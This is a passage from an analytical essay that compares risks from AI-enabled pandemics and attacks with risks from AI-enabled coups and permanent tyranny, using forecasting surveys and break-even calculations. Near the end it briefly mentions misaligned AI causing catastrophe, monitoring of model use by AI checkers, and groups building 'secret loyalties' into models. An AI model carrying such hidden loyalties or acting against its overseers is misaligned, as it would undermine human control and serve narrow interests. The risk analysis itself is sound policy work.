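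| Tournament biorisk experts | Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity | World | 3% by 2100 | No | ≈1.2% | ≈3.8% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Engineered pathogen causes extinction | World | 0.01% by 2100 | Yes | ≈0.004% | ≈0.013% |
| Tournament biorisk experts | Engineered pathogen causes extinction | World | 1% by 2100 | Yes | ≈0.4% | ≈1.3% |

The century column is the less reliable of the two, because Davidson expects the danger of a coup to pass within a few years and the 78% comes from extending a forecast for 2028 alone over a hundred years.

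The tournament's best-known extinction figures are for AI and are easy to use here by mistake. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) quotes medians of 0.38% from the superforecasters and 3% from the AI experts for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The superforecasters' median for engineered pathogens was about a fortieth of their figure for AI.

### Any epidemic against any coup

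The highest epidemic forecast in the table is 36% over 30 years, and Davidson's figure for a coup is 10%. The break-even ratio is therefore about 3.6, meaning that the two risks matter equally if a coup, once it happens, is 3.6 times as likely as an epidemic to end in permanent loss. If one epidemic in a thousand were permanent, between three and four coups in a thousand would have to be permanent too.

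The 0.2% a year from Parry and colleagues' later survey makes an epidemic less likely than a coup, at 6% compared with 10%. For the two to be equally likely to cause a permanent failure, the epidemic has to be about 1.7 times as likely as the coup to become permanent. In Righetti's AI scenario, the epidemic is the more likely event, so the coup has to be 2.7 times as likely as the epidemic to become permanent. The usual assumption that the concentrated failure is rarer therefore holds for only some of these forecasts, even though the coup estimate covers only one country.

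Over a longer period, an epidemic becomes more likely relative to a coup. If the danger of a coup passes within 30 years while epidemics stay possible, the highest forecast gives a 78% chance of an epidemic over a century and a 10% chance of a coup, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

Dividing one probability by the other works only if a permanent loss is equally bad in both cases. The full version is

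**Break-even ratio = (chance of epidemic ÷ chance of coup) × (loss if the epidemic is permanent ÷ loss if the coup is permanent)**

Humanity would lose nearly its whole future in an epidemic from which civilisation never recovered, but only part of it under a permanent American dictatorship that never spread. If that part is a fifth, the second bracket equals 5 and the ratio rises from 3.6 to 18. But a leader who came to rule the whole world cruelly could do more harm than extinction, in which case the ratio would fall below 3.6.

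If we count the pathogen risk over 30 years instead of to 2100, a smaller share of coups must become permanent to match the tournament's extinction forecasts, too. The required share falls from the earlier one in ten to one in 26 using the biorisk experts' forecast, and from one in a thousand to one in 2,600 using the superforecasters'. The earlier shares are a fairer comparison if the danger of a coup ends early, since the danger from pathogens presumably doesn't.

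Most epidemics and most coups would end, and the ratio leaves out the harm they do before then. The expected harm from an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is much smaller than that from a national tyranny. At 1.5% a year, we should expect 0.45 epidemics in 30 years. If each killed 100,000 people who had 40 years left to live, the expected loss would be 1.8 million years of life. A 10% chance of an autocracy that rules 340 million Americans for 14 years, the historical average for such regimes, means 476 million expected person-years of autocracy. The two harms would be equal only if a year under the regime were as bad as losing a day and a half of life.

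With Righetti's typical epidemic of 2.5 million deaths, the equivalent is about five weeks of life for each year of autocracy. I suspect many people would give up a day and a half of life to avoid a year of autocracy, but far fewer would give up five weeks.

 The sum leaves out illness, economic damage and anyone the regime kills.

### Permanent events only

Events that are by definition permanent, or nearly so, need no break-even share, because every case counts in full. The chance of lasting world totalitarianism is 0.3% per century on Clare's figure and 0.5% on Caplan's. The chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen is 1.3% or 0.013%, depending on the group.

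| Pathogen forecast | Against Clare's 0.3% | Against Caplan's 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Biorisk experts, ≈1.3% | Extinction ≈4 times as likely | Extinction ≈2.5 times as likely |
| Superforecasters, ≈0.013% | Tyranny ≈24 times as likely | Tyranny ≈40 times as likely |

If the experts' forecast is right, permanent tyranny would have to be between two and a half and four times as bad as extinction to matter as much. That is possible if the worst rulers would cause enormous suffering, but hard to believe if the regime is merely stifling. If the superforecasters are right, tyranny would matter more even if it were only a twentieth as bad as extinction. The experts' median comes from only seven people, so the ranking could depend on who happened to answer the closing survey.

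Three corrections make the gap less clear. The first is to count permanent collapse as well as extinction. The earlier guess was that 1% to 10% of the engineered pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity, but not everyone, lead to permanent collapse. Adding those cases raises the superforecasters' figure to between 0.02% and 0.1% per century, so the estimate for tyranny is only three to 22 times as high. The experts' figure hardly changes.

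The pathogen forecasts also include state-made weapons, which are not distributed misuse. The superforecasters expected non-state actors to carry out about a fifth of large biological attacks. If the same share applied to extinction, the experts' 1.3% would drop to about 0.26%, slightly below Clare's estimate for tyranny. The non-state share may well be higher for a pathogen that could kill everyone.

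For concentrated failures, neither Clare's figure nor Caplan's includes a regime that locks in its rule over a single large country. In the earlier illustration, including that case nearly doubled Clare's expected loss.

The estimates are also hard to compare because Clare and Caplan estimated the risk of permanent tyranny, while other people forecast the risk from pathogens. The superforecasters gave lower extinction risks than the specialists for both AI and pathogens, and they would probably have given a low figure for permanent tyranny too. If their figure were an eighth of Clare's, the same ratio as between their forecast and the AI experts', tyranny would still be about three times as likely as extinction by pathogen. If it were a hundredth of his, as with the biorisk experts, tyranny would be about a quarter as likely as extinction by pathogen.

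### Surveys that asked the same people about both

Asking one group about both dangers removes that problem. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and the same share did for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Slightly more respondents chose "extreme" for authoritarian control. Grace and colleagues point out that a respondent might find a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that their results can't separate these reasons. The two scenarios could therefore have received equal scores even if respondents thought one was more likely and the other more permanent.

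AI Impacts, the research group behind that survey, ran another round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, between 69% and 72% of respondents were seriously concerned about each of dangerous groups, authoritarian control and growing inequality. The near-tie had lasted more than a year. Only about 10% of invited researchers replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

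A poll by the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers to choose one main danger for the next ten years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% chose malicious use and 28.2% chose structural effects, which include a few companies gaining too much power. This gives misuse a slight edge at best, because malicious use included disinformation, which governments also spread, and the structural category included unplanned economic upheaval.

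In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each scenario was to have been the cause. Among the 75 who responded, the median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of five scenarios, including war and deliberate misuse, and 20% for all other scenarios combined.

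*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defines its misuse scenario as covering harm by "one or more actors", which includes both dictators and terrorists. Someone who gave misuse 12% might have been thinking only of coups. The respondents were also very unsure, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and at least one person gave each scenario a probability of 70% or more. A co-author confirmed on the forum LessWrong that the definition also included catastrophes that better AI would have prevented, and accepted that respondents might not have read it that way.

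*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives separate probabilities for the two dangers. Its 272 experts answered in three rounds in late 2025 and read one another's reasons between rounds. On average, they gave a 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks using AI would do catastrophic harm by late 2030, and an 18% chance that centralised power would. The uncertainty ranges, 15% to 28% and 12% to 25%, mostly overlap. Taken at face value, the averages give a break-even ratio of only 1.2.

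But very different harms counted as "catastrophic", including more than a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million. If it is, if even a tenth of the 18% for centralisation was for lock-in, and if a typical weapons catastrophe killed a million people, then that tenth, weighted by deaths, would outweigh the entire weapons figure by more than eight to one. The centralisation category also covered unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so much of the 18% may have nothing to do with tyranny.

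The probabilities also look high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of another expert panel in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, and the chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 from any cause involving AI. It is hard to see how weapons and cyberattacks alone could have a 21% chance of doing at least $100 billion in damage or killing a million people by 2030. Saeri and colleagues also counted less tangible harms, which may account for some of the difference.

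The median expert on the institute's panel also gives a 5% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, an AI-related catastrophe will occur by 2050 and kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The same panel gives roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Interpolating between the panel's figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about a 3% chance of the mass-death catastrophe by 2040, so two of these democracies becoming authoritarian by then is about eight times as likely.

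This reverses the common starting point, but it doesn't settle much. A country can become authoritarian without anyone using AI to seize power, and it can become democratic again. The catastrophe could come from a misaligned AI system rather than an attacker. If we nevertheless apply the earlier 2% to 40% range for non-recovery from pandemics of that size, the chance of a permanent catastrophe by 2040 is between 0.06% and 1.2%. The political event would carry the same risk if between one in 400 and one in 20 such events led to an equally bad permanent loss.

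### How one danger can lead to the other

All these comparisons treat the two failures as separate, but one could cause the other. Barak describes how this might happen in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* A terrorist group uses AI in an attack that is serious but well short of catastrophic. The American government panics and stops the general release of new models, reserving the best systems for national security and the laboratories' own research. China starts a secret programme in response, and eventually one country thinks it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

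The attack in that story would add almost nothing to a forecast of mass deaths, but it matters because of the policy it provokes. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a more general pattern in which a series of smaller, connected disruptions gradually crosses critical thresholds. The permanent harm then comes from the whole series, so an estimate of the share of attacks that cause permanent harm would miss it unless the estimate included everything that followed each attack.

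An example shows how much a link can change the sum. Take the 36% chance of an epidemic and the 10% chance of a coup over 30 years. Suppose that one epidemic in a thousand and three coups in a hundred directly cause permanent loss (both shares are invented), and that these losses are equally bad. With no link, epidemics contribute 0.036 percentage points of permanent loss and coups contribute 0.3, about eight times as much.

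Suppose that an epidemic doubles the chance of a coup, because a frightened public accepts emergency rule. Davidson's 10% presumably averages over futures with and without epidemics, so the chance of a coup would be 7.4% without an epidemic and 14.7% with one. Preventing every epidemic would then also lower the chance of a coup from 10% to 7.4%, which avoids another 0.08 points of permanent loss.

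| | No link | An epidemic doubles the chance of a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss avoided by preventing every epidemic | 0.04 points | 0.12 points |
| Permanent loss avoided by preventing every coup | 0.30 points | 0.30 points |
| Added chance of a coup worth accepting to halve the chance of an epidemic | 0.6 points | 1.9 points |

Preventing epidemics becomes about three times as valuable, although neither forecast has changed. The risks removed by the two kinds of prevention now add up to more than the total risk, because either one would stop the cases in which an epidemic leads to a permanent dictatorship.

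The bottom row is about central control. Suppose that putting the strongest AI into one project would halve the chance of an epidemic. If epidemics and coups are not linked, the project does more harm than good when it adds more than 0.6 percentage points to the chance of a coup. If they are linked, the threshold rises to 1.9 points, because fewer epidemics also means fewer occasions for a coup.

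That allowance shrinks if an insider might leak the project's models or a foreign government might steal them. Those models might be more dangerous than anything a company would have chosen to publish, and the world would then have both concentrated power and widely available weapons. With a 30% chance of a theft that cancels all the protection, the allowance falls from 1.9 points to 1.3.

Nobody has measured how much an epidemic raises the chance of a coup, and doubling it may overstate the effect. Barak cites COVID-19 stay-at-home orders as an example of the radical steps governments can take. Democracies later lifted those orders, which suggests that emergency rule usually ends. But their governments depended on human police and officials to enforce the rules, and an attacker who might strike again gives a ruler a better excuse to keep emergency powers than a fading virus does.

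The two dangers also share a cause, rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert put the chance of a mass-death AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The panel was also more worried about democracies if progress was rapid. A future with one of these failures is therefore more likely than average to contain the other, even if neither directly causes the other.

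Some measures reduce both risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts' figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12% when they assumed pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, and the figure for centralised power fell from 18% to 11%. They evidently didn't think that every precaution against one danger worsens the other. But they could imagine different precautions for each risk, so these figures aren't evidence that any single package would achieve both reductions. One expert called power centralisation perhaps the most stubborn risk because the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

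Barak suggests having AI systems check how people use powerful models, with precise limits on what the checkers may report and how long anyone keeps the data, and no human access to the data. This could catch somebody planning an attack without letting a company or government read everyone's conversations. But the protection depends on who writes the limits, since a government could add political opposition to the list of things to report. Barak would also give courts, legislators and journalists strong AI of their own, which would help them notice such a change.

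A pause in AI development is harder to classify. It could delay dangerous models, but Barak warns that it might entrench the leading companies by keeping others from catching up, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested bombs. Intrusive inspections could concentrate power further. He was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, combined control with complete openness about research and wide access to AI. That openness would make it harder for a group to build secret loyalties into a model, though attackers could also learn from it how to do so.
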